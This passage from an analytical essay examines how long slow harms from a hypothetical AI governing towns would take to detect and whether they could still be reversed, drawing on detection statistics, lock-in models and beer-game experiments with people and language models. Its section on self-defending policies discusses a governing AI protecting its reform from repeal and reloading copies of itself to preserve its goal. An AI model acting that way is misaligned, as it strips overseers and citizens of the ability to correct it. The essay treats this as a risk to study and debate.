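The figures in the table are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that months are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between one month and the next, the noise is effectively 1.7 times larger over long periods, and the 22-year delay grows to roughly 36 years.

CUSUM also needs a known baseline. Wang and Xie assume one because watchers usually have plenty of data from before the change, and they note that false alarms are harder to control without it. In the towns, a baseline requires years of records on missed benefits from before the AI took over, under the same definitions. The watcher must also decide in advance how large a shift to look for, or use a more elaborate version of CUSUM that estimates the size along the way. If nobody knows whether a reform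 will push an indicator up or down, the watcher can run two CUSUMs at once, one in each direction. Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007) analyse this arrangement in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*. Two procedures produce more false alarms than one, so both need higher thresholds.

### Why weaker harms can do more damage in total

The harms that take longest to detect often matter more in total than those that show up quickly.

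If the decline is steady, the loss after *t* years is *wt*, and the total over the *n* years before detection is *wn*²/2. Since *n* is proportional to *w*^(−2/3), the total is proportional to *w*^(−1/3), so it rises as the decline slows. At 5% per decade, detection takes 23.4 years, and by then the towns have lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their entire civic ability. At 1% per decade, they lose the equivalent of 2.4 years because detection takes 68.7 years.

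The faster decline is worse by another measure, the level of civic ability on the day of detection. It has removed almost 12% by then, while the slower one has removed only 7%. If the main worry is that the AI will fail and residents will have to take over again, the slower decline leaves them better able to do so. The running total is the right measure for harms that hurt people every year they last, such as illness or missing income.

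For a sudden worsening, the total harm before detection is the shift multiplied by the delay. Using the simple bound, this is *m* × log(*g*)/*c*, or 2*s*² log(*g*)/*m*, so a harm half as strong would do twice the damage. Under the exact formulas, a weaker harm still does more damage, but the increase is smaller. If 50 extra people a month miss their benefits, about 1,600 will have missed them by the time the alarm comes, compared with about 2,700 if it is ten extra people a month.

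Below a certain size, a smaller monthly harm does less total damage, because chance eventually sets off the alarm. With one extra person a month, the alarm comes after about 80 years on average, and only about 1,000 people have missed out by then. Ramtin and colleagues study an adversary trying to do as much damage as possible without setting off the alarm. They find that for large *g* the damage peaks when the shift is proportional to 1/√*g*. In the example with 1,200 months between false alarms, the most damaging shift is close to a tenth of the noise.

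That limit is less reassuring than it looks, because an alarm after 80 years is nearly indistinguishable from the false alarm that comes after 100 years with no harm. An investigator would probably find nothing convincing and reset the score to zero. The harm would then continue, even though the alarm would count as a detection in the mathematics.

### What the formulas leave out

All these waits are counted from when the indicator begins to move. Many harms also have a latency, a period in which the damage is under way but nothing measurable has changed, and this adds to the wait. If former councillors kept their full ability for ten years and only then began to decline, proof would arrive 33.4 years after the handover instead of 23.4. Some recorded latencies are far longer than ten years.

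The formulas also apply only if someone collects the data, and it is generous to assume a monthly index of civic ability. A survey every five years, with the same 10% noise, would take about 64 years to reveal the decline. A careful survey with 2% noise would take about 22. If nobody collects the indicator, no alarm will ever come. If a survey begins only once people become suspicious, the wait for detection starts then, and the earlier baseline can't be recovered.

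Even a clear trend does not show what caused it. Civic ability might be falling because of the AI, because the population is ageing, or because people spend their evenings on their phones. If it was already falling before the AI arrived, analysts have to show that it began falling faster, which is harder than showing that it fell.

The problem gets worse when a government changes many things together. *The effects of competition and bundled payment on patient reported outcome measures* evaluates a reform of hip replacement surgery that introduced patient choice, new providers and a bundled payment at the same time, so the researchers could not separate their effects. They also had only one year of data from before the reform, so they could not check whether the groups they compared had been following the same trend.

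Ordinary governments cause this difficulty too. *Strengthening tobacco control research* notes that many social policies are highly correlated, so places with one often have others, and that adjusting for this can make estimates less precise. If two policies have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error for the effect of each is about three times what it would be if they were unrelated. If the correlation is 1, the data contain only the sum of the two effects, and collecting more years of the same data will not separate them. The same would be true of fifty reforms that a governing AI introduced everywhere in one spring. Overseers might learn after two decades that something had harmed the towns and still not know which reform to reverse.

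### When every town changes at once

Researchers usually separate a reform's effects from everything else by using a comparison group. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* describes a common method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure the change over time in places that adopted a policy, then subtract the change in similar places that did not. A recession or a hard winter affects both groups, so the subtraction removes its effect. The method relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

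A comparison group also speeds up detection, because it cancels out shocks that hit every town, which cause much of the noise in a national index. Suppose half the towns keep their councils, and the difference between the two halves has noise of 2% instead of 10%. With the same correlation of 0.5, the wait to detect a decline of 5% per decade drops from 23.4 years to 7.9. If the AI reformed every town at once, it would add more than fifteen years to the detection delay. The gain from a comparison group is smaller if the reform also affects the unreformed towns, for example because their clerks expect it to reach them and leave for other work.

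Without unreformed towns, analysts can still compare the country with its own past. This works tolerably well for sudden harms. If missed benefits jump in the month when the front desks close, the timing is evidence that the closures caused the jump. A slow harm appears as a slight decline starting around the time of the reform, which is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that began around then.

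Comparing reformed towns with each other does not solve this. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that when everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, standard study designs fail to find it and pick out only signs of who is most susceptible. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would not show up there as a cause of lung cancer, since it could not explain why one person fell ill and another did not. Researchers would have to compare that population with one that smokes less, and Marmot notes that they traditionally distrust such comparisons because the people who fell ill may not be the ones who smoked.

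For the towns, that would mean finding another country that still has councils and is otherwise similar enough. Researchers who compared towns only within their own country would find that civic ability had fallen furthest in those with older residents or fewer clubs. They might well recommend more clubs and miss the effect of losing the councils, since every town had lost them.

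## When is a harm past repair by the time it is found?

A harm that takes 23.4 years to detect may still be reversible. Without obstacles, the country could return control of the towns to their councils and civic ability would recover, though the overshoot would have caused some bad decades. The harm becomes permanent only if something prevents that recovery. Several things can, some of them long before the harm is detected.

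### Thresholds and hysteresis

Hysteresis is the property that removing a cause does not bring back the earlier state. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, shows how it could arise when AI takes over the searching, diagnosing and experimenting that keep people able to cope with new problems. Let *z* be that ability, from 0 to 1, and *s* the amount of exploring that people still do themselves. Then

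*z*′ = *ηs* *z*^*γ* (1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting, with *η* and *ρ* setting their speeds. The exponent *γ* is greater than 1, so people with little ability left learn very slowly. They lack mentors, routines and earlier experience to build on.

On a graph with AI use on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and ability on the vertical axis, an upper line shows the level where ability settles. With the numbers Battu uses for illustration, this line starts at 0.95 without AI and slopes gently down to 0.80 when AI use is 0.40. It then steepens and ends at 0.50 when AI use reaches 0.58. Past that point, ability can only fall towards zero. From the end of the upper line, a lower branch runs back to the left, passing through 0.20 at an AI use of 0.40 and reaching about 0.05 at no AI use. Ability recovers to the upper line if it is above this lower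 branch, but falls towards zero if it is below.

Suppose heavy AI use lasts until ability has dropped to 0.04, and the country then gives up AI entirely. The comfortable level of 0.95 is possible again, but people are below the watershed, so their ability keeps falling. Only training that lifts them back over the watershed would help.

Battu has not fitted the model to data, but its numbers are rather encouraging for the towns. People would have to lose about 95% of their ability before withdrawing the AI would no longer restore it, and the towns will have lost 12% by the time analysts detect the decline. A higher *γ* could raise the watershed considerably, and nobody knows the right value. If *γ* is below 1, there is no trap and ability recovers smoothly. The harm also turns into a benefit if the AI prompts people to explore more, for example by asking for their diagnosis before giving its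 own.

### How far, and for how long?

Crossing a threshold starts a collapse but does not complete it. *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) examines how long the climate could stay past a threshold and still recover. One example is the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north, which the study assumed would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4°C. In one simulation, warming peaked 1°C above that threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The current lost more than three quarters of its strength and never recovered. In another, warming peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled within 1,150 years, and the current weakened sharply but recovered. Recovery began only once warming was well below 4°C, so returning to the threshold would not have been enough.

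For a smooth, symmetric overshoot, the system escapes collapse if

*χ* < 16 *τ*²/*t*²

Here *t* is the time spent above the threshold, *τ* is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance, and *χ* is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the final level. Because *t* is squared, the system can survive an overshoot four times as large if the time above the threshold is halved.

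Suppose the country can safely hand over at most 2,000 towns to the AI and will eventually reduce the number to 1,000. Suppose also that civic ability recovers from a small disturbance in ten years. If the AI takes 1,000 towns over the limit, *χ* is 1 and the country has 40 years to get back under it. If the AI takes 4,000 over the limit, the country has 20 years.

The climate models behind this are deliberately simple. Most have a single timescale, and their thresholds are assumptions taken from earlier work. A collapse in one system might also lower the threshold of another. Two of the four systems that Ritchie and colleagues studied, the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon, could survive an overshoot for only years or decades. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the study's co-author Peter Cox concluded that it is always worth trying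 to slow and reverse warming. Another scientist, Lade, worried that people would misread the paper as permission to wait a century.

As far as thresholds alone are concerned, though, slowness helps the overseers. If everything about a harm happens ten times more slowly, the country can stay over the threshold ten times as long. Detection takes only about 4.6 times as long, by the trend formula for a steady decline, provided the noise stays the same.

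But other obstacles to repair build up just as fast when the harm is slower. Councillors retire, towns sell their halls and parliaments pass laws at the same pace whether civic ability is falling by 5% a decade or by 1%.

### Lost skills and the people who held them

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models what happens when people decide for themselves whether to rely on AI. Each person works either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's own skill, between 0 and 1, and work done with AI is worth a fixed amount *b*, whoever does it. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI. Every so often, each person looks at someone else chosen at random and may copy them, and is more likely to if the other person is doing better.

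In this model, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI beats an expert, meaning *b* is above 1. A population that already relies on AI gives it up only if *b* is below a much lower level, which is 0.32 with Lambiotte's usual settings. Between those levels, either everyone ends up using AI or no one does, depending on how the population started.

The gap exists because the first person to give up AI has almost no skill left, does badly at first, and may go back to AI before improving. Independent work spreads only if each such holdout converts, on average, more than one other person before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the holdout's average skill over that time exceeds *b*. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for a return to independent work from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, since a holdout starts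 with almost no skill either way, but faster forgetting makes it easier for a population to tip into dependence in the first place.

A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. Lambiotte ran simulations in which 2% of decisions were open to random experiment and *b* temporarily rose from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might when prices are low. Every population went back to working mostly without AI when the boost lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17, even though *b* had returned to 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

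Average skill is also a poor guide to whether people can go back. When 70% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6, a population can either recover or fail to. It recovers if the skill belongs mostly to people still working without AI, whose skill counts about three times as much as that of AI users. In one set of runs, the best prediction from average skill was right 81% of the time, while a calculation that also included who held the skill was right 97% of the time. So even with a perfect national index of civic ability, overseers might not know whether the towns could still return to self-government.

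Lambiotte did not fit the model to data either. The people in the model are identical, meet at random and never think ahead. The trap shrinks, and can disappear, if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it. Lambiotte cites reports that experienced endoscopists lost skill after routine AI assistance. These reports support the model's erosion of skill but not its thresholds.

The model also fits the towns imperfectly, because a parliament could order every town to restore its council at once, so no holdout would have to win over the others. But the restored councils would need time to learn. If people close about 63% of the gap to full skill in ten years, then by Lambiotte's learning rule, councils that start from nothing need nine years to match an AI worth 0.6 and 23 years to match one worth 0.9. The order would have to stay in force through the elections in those years, with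 voters who remember better services.

Whether even that would work depends on how fast people with no skill learn, and the two models disagree about this. In Lambiotte's model they learn fastest, even if nobody around them has any skill, while in Battu's they hardly learn at all. The first town councils in history had no experienced councillors to teach them, so people can evidently learn the work from scratch, though those councils didn't have to manage a modern town's budget. An AI that can run a town could perhaps also coach its successors, which would help a good deal unless the residents wanted their council back because they had stopped trusting the AI.

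### Arrangements that everyone else uses

An arrangement can also be hard to leave because so many others have adopted it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can beat a better one once enough people use it, because each user makes it more useful to the next. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends this to people who hand work to AI without checking the results. The benefit to each of them, when *n* people do it, is

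*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

The benefit to each user is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *rn* is the advantage of doing what others do. In Arthur's version, more users always make a technology more attractive. Hila lets quality fall once use passes a certain point, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. If *P*/*C* falls from 10 to 7 while *rn* grows from 0 to 5, the benefit to each user rises from 10 to 12 even though quality has fallen.

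Hila also describes the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does best by delegating while everyone else checks, but all of them would be better off if everyone checked than if nobody did. This explains why people would check too little, but not why they couldn't go back to checking, since in a single round of the dilemma delegating is the better choice for each person whatever happened before. The dependence on history comes from the *rn* term.

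In the bad outcome, which Hila calls delegation lock-in, careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with those who don't check. Alternatively, a minority may keep checking, institutions may require it through audits, disclosure rules and penalties, or people in small groups may talk and agree on a standard. Hila adds that lock-in could break down if enough undetected errors pile up. No data or simulations support the argument, so it is better evidence that lock-in could happen than that it will.

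Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 towns use the AI's format for permits, and banks and builders no longer accept any other. If a single town restored its council and abandoned the format, banks and builders would reject its permits. A parliament that still had the power could move all the towns together, so this obstacle is weaker for a government than for an individual.

### When stopping does harm

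A government with the power to switch the AI off may still hesitate, because by then the AI is paying out benefits, scheduling repairs and running the buses. Switching it off might mean a terrible winter, while letting it run for another year reduces civic ability by only another 0.5%, which nobody will notice. Each government has a good reason to leave the decision to the next one, and switching the AI off gets harder as more services depend on it. After forty such decisions, the total loss may be far worse than the winter would have been.

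This kind of dependence is easy to miss because it has little effect on ordinary work. In Battu's model, people with low ability can follow an established routine well but struggle to switch to a different one when conditions change. Their chance of switching in a given time is roughly proportional to e^(−*q*/*z*), where *q* is the difficulty of the switch and *z* is their ability. Halving *z* squares that factor, so one in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand. A town could have excellent services every year and find out only when the AI failed that its people could no longer run them any other way.

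### A policy that defends itself

These obstacles can arise without anyone wanting to keep the harmful policy. A governing AI might also keep it deliberately, especially if it undervalues what people are losing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could make institutions last far longer than any have before. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

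Rulers have always had trouble controlling the future because they die, their successors want different things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. A dominant power with AGI could give an AI system the goal and the means of enforcing a particular constitution, and store copies of the system in several places. As the system learned and changed, the power could reload an original copy to check that later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

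The arrangement could become permanent even if nobody made it so at the outset. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the case of the towns, each extension would look temporary, so there may be no moment at which overseers could see the reversal window close.

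MacAskill argues that the effects of one arrangement could last, even though history has never stood still for long. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks technology could remove the main causes of change, such as the deaths of leaders, unexpected inventions and competition from rivals. He is confident only that this is likely enough to matter, not that it will happen.

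In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the case for lock-in that MacAskill had made earlier in *What We Owe the Future*. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, Hanson writes, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but it rots. He argues that values would stay fixed everywhere only if one power with stable values took over the world. He thinks only an AI that very quickly outgrew everyone else might manage this, which he considers unlikely. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could end up causing it. Holden Karnofsky takes the idea of lock-in seriously, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists it among the weakest parts of his own case that this century is so important, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

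Hanson's examples are strong evidence that human institutions won't stay fixed, but weaker evidence that an AI would change if it could check itself against an old copy. The copy can confirm that a successor has the same goal, but it still has to apply that goal to situations its designers never imagined, as Madison would if he were alive today.

Most of this dispute is about whether values could last as long as civilisation does, but a much shorter period is enough to harm the towns. If an AI sincerely believes its reform is good and protects it from repeal for thirty years, the AI will have outlasted everyone who sat on a council.

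### The reversal window in the towns

If the harm begins with the change, repair is possible only if the reversal window *E* is longer than the detection delay *D* and the reaction delay *r* together:

*E* > *D* + *r*

This is the minimum, because the rebuilding has to fit into the window as well.

Suppose that 15 years after the handover, everyone who served on a council has died, moved away or become too old to teach. Analysts detect the decline after 23.4 years, more than eight years too late. If parliament needs two years to debate and legislate, analysts have to detect the decline within 13 years. By the trend formula, that would require an index with monthly noise of about 4% instead of 10%. Otherwise, repair would have to remain possible for more than 25 years, which is what rules that keep changes reversible try to achieve.

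Repair gets harder throughout the 15 years, rather than suddenly becoming impossible at the end. If the councillors leave at a steady pace, a third of them are still around after ten years and about an eighth after thirteen. A country that missed the window could still start again from nothing if it were willing to put up with bad local government for a generation. But the index would give little warning of that difficulty. In the year of detection, it would still show 88% of the original civic ability, even though nobody who had ever chaired a council meeting would be left.

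## How well do people and AI systems handle late feedback?

The delayed equation describes a controller that never allows for its own delay. A person or an AI system could do better, for example by holding back while earlier decisions take effect. Researchers have tested both in games where the results of a decision arrive weeks later, and most human players do not hold back.

### The beer game

In the beer game, which management schools have used since the 1960s, four players run a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed to a customer, and tries to keep the whole team's costs low without talking to the others. Only the retailer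 sees what customers buy, which is four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers raised their orders by four cases a week, but orders at the factory rose, on average, by 28. Players first ran out of beer, with backlogs peaking at 35 cases on average, and then built up about 40 cases in stock. The average team paid ten times as much as it would have with a simple formula that used only the information the players had.

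Sterman found that the players' own orders fitted a formula of the same kind:

order = expected demand + *k* (target − stock − *b* × beer on order)

Here *k* is the gain, the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average *b* was 0.34, so players ignored about two thirds of the beer they had already ordered. Only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of their outstanding orders into account. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

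One factory player ignored pending orders altogether and ordered 65% of the shortage every week. Beer took three weeks to brew, so this player had ordered nearly twice the shortage before the first batch arrived. The factory's orders climbed to 50 cases a week, although the distributor never ordered more than 20, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock.

The cheapest version of the formula has *k* = 1 and *b* = 1. Each week it orders the whole shortage minus everything already on order. A controller can therefore use a high gain safely, despite the delay, if it keeps track of its pending corrections. A governing AI could do the same in the towns by subtracting the training it has already arranged from the shortfall in civic ability.

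Nobody knows how much civic ability a year on a practice council produces, whereas a player in the beer game knows that ten cases ordered will become ten cases delivered. Suppose the AI arranges just enough training to close a shortfall of 100 points, and the training works 50% better than expected. Residents end up 50 points past the target, even though the AI has kept perfect track of the training it arranged, and the surveys don't show the overshoot for ten years.

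The players also misjudged where the swings came from. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what customers had bought, most drew a wave that peaked somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week. They blamed the customers for raising demand and then cutting it, and few suspected their own orders. Some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought that better forecasts of demand would have helped, but Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persist even when every player knows the likely range of demand. (The bullwhip effect is the growth of these swings from the retailer to the factory.)

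### Managing alone

Each player in the beer game controls only a quarter of the supply chain, so some of the trouble comes from poor coordination, which a single governing AI might avoid. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to each manage a simulated fish stock alone. They had exclusive rights to their fish, so they had no reason to race anyone for them. They still built up 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

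In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes had people set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had already stripped much of the lichen. All of them allowed too much grazing. They knew from the start that the resource was in trouble, so they can't have made this mistake because they failed to notice the damage. Moxnes's explanation is that people treat the problem as static and do not think through how the lichen and the herd change over time.

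Even very simple accumulation confuses people. In one well-known task, students see a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute. More than 90% can say when most people entered and when most left, but fewer than half can say when the store was fullest. It is fullest when the number leaving overtakes the number entering, because until then the crowd is still growing. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) reports a series of experiments in which difficulty with graphs, unfamiliar settings and lack of motivation did not explain such mistakes.

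The people who oversee the towns could make the same mistake. Suppose practice had been replacing 2% of civic ability a year, and that rate recovers to 2.3%. A headline saying that practice is up 15% would be true and would sound like good news, but civic ability would still be falling, because 2.5% is lost each year.

### Language models in the beer game

Newer language models play the beer game much better than older ones. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play all four roles and compared the resulting costs with those of more than 100 students. Costs were about twice the students' with GPT-4o mini, an older model. They were 33% lower than the students' with its successor, GPT-5 mini, and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reasons before it answers.

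*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement in how much orders swing. The median variance of orders was 23 with GPT-4.1 and 14 with GPT-5, against 20 and 31 in two experiments with people. Customer demand had a variance of only 6.7, so even GPT-5's orders typically had about twice the variance of demand.

All these models are now old. In November 2026, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee) tested four newer models in a similar chain, where orders took four days to arrive and imports came through a port. It compared the models with a simple rule that counts everything on order, and with a rule that imitates Sterman's players.

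| Who places the orders | Cost above the simple rule in normal weather | Share of pending orders counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69% to 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | At most 27% |
| Rule imitating Sterman's players | 116% | 34% |

All four models did better than the rule that imitates human players, and three of them counted far more of their pending orders than people do. Sonnet counted even less than people, yet its orders didn't swing wildly in normal weather. This is probably because it corrected only 6% to 8% of a shortage per day, compared with 26% for the human rule. Multiplying Sonnet's daily fraction by the four-day delay gives roughly 0.3, below the 0.37 at which the delayed equation begins to overshoot. The drawback of these small corrections was that Sonnet held more stock than it needed.

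### Acting on a warning

This experiment uses a typhoon to test whether acting on suspicion, before there is proof, can avoid the detection delay. On day 11, every company received a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update changed the chance to 70% or 30%. The port then closed with the updated probability.

In the best precaution that Joo and colleagues tried, only the importer, which depended directly on the port, built up extra stock, and it aimed to cover half the expected shortage. But Sol, Opus and Sonnet ordered about two to four times the extra beer ordered by a rule that covered the whole expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port did not supply them directly, and this drew beer away from the importer.

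The warning raised average costs for all four models. For Terra and Sol, the increase could be due to chance, since the experiment used only ten patterns of customer demand. Opus and Sonnet, however, did worse with the warning on all ten. False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused between 44% and 90% of the losses. Sonnet also kept ordering extra during the closure, when nothing could get through.

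A governing AI that responded this way to every suspected harm in the towns would replace one overshoot with another. The models ran at a low reasoning setting with a single version of the instructions, so more reasoning or better instructions might fix much of this. The simple rule shows that they could have responded usefully.

### The same game, played twice

Good average results can hide very bad single runs. When Long and colleagues repeated the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customers and instructions, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Small differences in early orders grew over time and as they passed up the supply chain, even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

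In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) saw even larger differences with three small models from 2026: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Orders at the far end of Luna's chain had 8 times the variance of customer demand in one game and 134 times in a second run with the same customers. All three models amplified swings in demand, largely because they often ordered nothing for a while and then ordered a large batch. Amar played only three patterns of demand and twelve rounds per game, which is too few to rank the models, but the results show that recent models don't always play steadily.

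When a country hands its towns to a governing AI, the spread of possible outcomes matters as much as the average, because only one of those outcomes will happen. A company, by contrast, can tolerate an occasional bad month if the average is good.

Long and colleagues tried to make the agents steadier. Taking the most common of 100 answers for every order did not help, which suggests the models had a poor strategy and were not just making random slips. Capping each agent's budget cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, because it prevented panic orders. Training worked best. After Qwen-3 4B practised on simulated games and learned from their costs, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

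That training depended on a simulator that reproduces the beer game exactly and shows within moments what each order eventually cost. Nobody has such a simulator for a society. The training also needed results from the whole chain. When Long and colleagues trained each company separately on its own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme ones still occurred. An AI trained separately on permits, buses and road repairs would have the same weakness if nobody measured how those services affected civic ability.

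### Fisheries run by AI agents

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests whether AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, a lake holds up to 100 fish. Each month every agent chooses how many to take, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100. The stock collapses if it falls below five. Five agents can take ten fish each per month indefinitely, but if each takes eleven, the lake is empty in the fourth month.

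*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few models in the original GovSim experiments could sustain the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. Those models are more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. GovSim also has hardly any detection delay. Agents see the size of the fish stock every month, and if each agent takes one extra fish, the next count reflects it. GovSim therefore tests restraint and foresight more than the ability to act on late information.

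*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has five AI agents write fishing laws and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the fishery can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing a member, but they almost never passed them. This refusal may be to their credit, but it shows that a reaction delay can remain after a group has identified a problem and a remedy, even when no humans are involved.

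### When people respond to a late government

In these games, the player manages beer or fish. A government manages people, who watch what it does and adjust. Itkin models an institution that punishes rule-breaking using out-of-date information. Let *x* be the share of people who break the rules, *a* what they gain by it, *C* the cost of being punished, and *p* the chance of punishment, which depends on how much rule-breaking there was *T* ago:

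*x*′(*t*) = *x*(1 − *x*)[*a* − *C* *p*(*x*(*t* − *T*))]

Rule-breaking spreads when it pays and shrinks when it doesn't. The chance of punishment rises from near zero to near one as rule-breaking passes a threshold, and a number *q* sets how sharply it rises. Without delay, rule-breaking settles at a level *x*₀ where the expected punishment cancels the gain. With delay, it settles only if *T* is below a critical value:

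critical delay = π / [2*qa* *x*₀(1 − *x*₀)(1 − *a*/*C*)]

A sharper response therefore becomes unstable at a shorter delay. With Itkin's example numbers, the critical delay falls from 0.47 units of time when *q* is 10 to about 0.25 when *q* is 20. This is the stability limit from the simple delayed equation, where the gain now depends partly on sharpness.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. More radical behaviour brought larger benefits and heavier punishment. Fixed agents chose at random with set probabilities and ignored the institution. Reactive agents responded only to the latest alarm level and turned radical as soon as it was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had worked in similar situations. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that Itkin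 classed as "runaway".

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" here means large swings that stay within bounds, not endless growth. A run counts as runaway if the share of radicals exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. In those runs, the average share over the second half never exceeded 30%. The percentages also depend on Itkin's choice of threshold. At a delay of 20, 100% of runs with reactive agents count as runaway if the threshold is 30% radicals, and 64% do if it is 50%.

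Reactive agents were stable in every run without delay, but most runs became unstable once the delay reached three steps. The agents all turned radical when the alarm was low, and by the time punishment came, they had seen the alarm rise and turned back. Similarly, if the governing AI used figures several years old to fine towns for neglecting council training, towns that watched only the current fines would neglect training whenever fines were low and rush back to it whenever fines rose.

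Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay because agents remember earlier punishments. This was true for the longer delays, but even without any delay the learning agents were stable in only about 42% of runs, while the reactive agents were stable in all of them, so learning itself caused some instability. The fixed agents were stable in every run because they ignored punishment, which makes them a poor model for governing, since punishment can't deter people who ignore it.

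In the simulation, too, with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaways rose from 16% of runs at the gentlest response to 64% at the sharpest.

In most of these experiments the institution follows a fixed rule, so they test how people respond to a government that reacts late, not how skilfully an AI could govern. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how hard to punish but received its information just as late. Runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while milder swings rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs in each group, the improvement may be due to chance.

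### Would a more capable AI still overshoot?

Results so far give good reason to expect that a more capable AI would avoid the mistakes people make in the beer game. A short formula already avoids most of them, and the best recent model performs within 4% of a similar rule. The over-ordering by GPT-4o mini, or even by Sonnet 5.5, is a poor guide to how a governing AI would behave.

But players in these games have most of the information they need to plan. They know the costs, the length of the delays and the effect of an order, and they see the results within weeks. A governing AI would have to work out all of this for civic ability while the harm was under way. A perfect score in the beer game would show that an AI can manage a known delay, but not that it can recognise one nobody has told it about.

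Some delays also limit even the most capable players. In the typhoon experiment, the importer had to order by day 12 for beer to arrive before the port closed, but the better forecast came on day 15. Across 1,000 demand patterns, the best precaution that Joo and colleagues tried saved only about a ninth of what the typhoon was expected to cost a well-run supply chain. They tested simple rules, so a more sophisticated one might save more, but no rule could bring in beer while the port was closed.

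The findings about people may stay relevant for longer than those about any AI model, because people remain involved in oversight. An AI that correctly counted its own corrections that had not yet taken effect would sometimes stop ordering council training while the surveys still showed a shortfall. Overseers who think like most of Sterman's players would see this as neglect and might well order the AI to do more.

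## How long have real slow harms gone unrecognised?

Players in the beer game see what an order cost them within weeks. Outside games, convincing evidence of harm has taken anywhere from three days to half a century to emerge. The cases in the table are two products that caused physical harm, two automated benefit systems and two uses of AI. None of them involves a governing AI.

| Case | Start | First warning | Accepted evidence | End of the action | Repair |
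|---|---|---|---|---|---|
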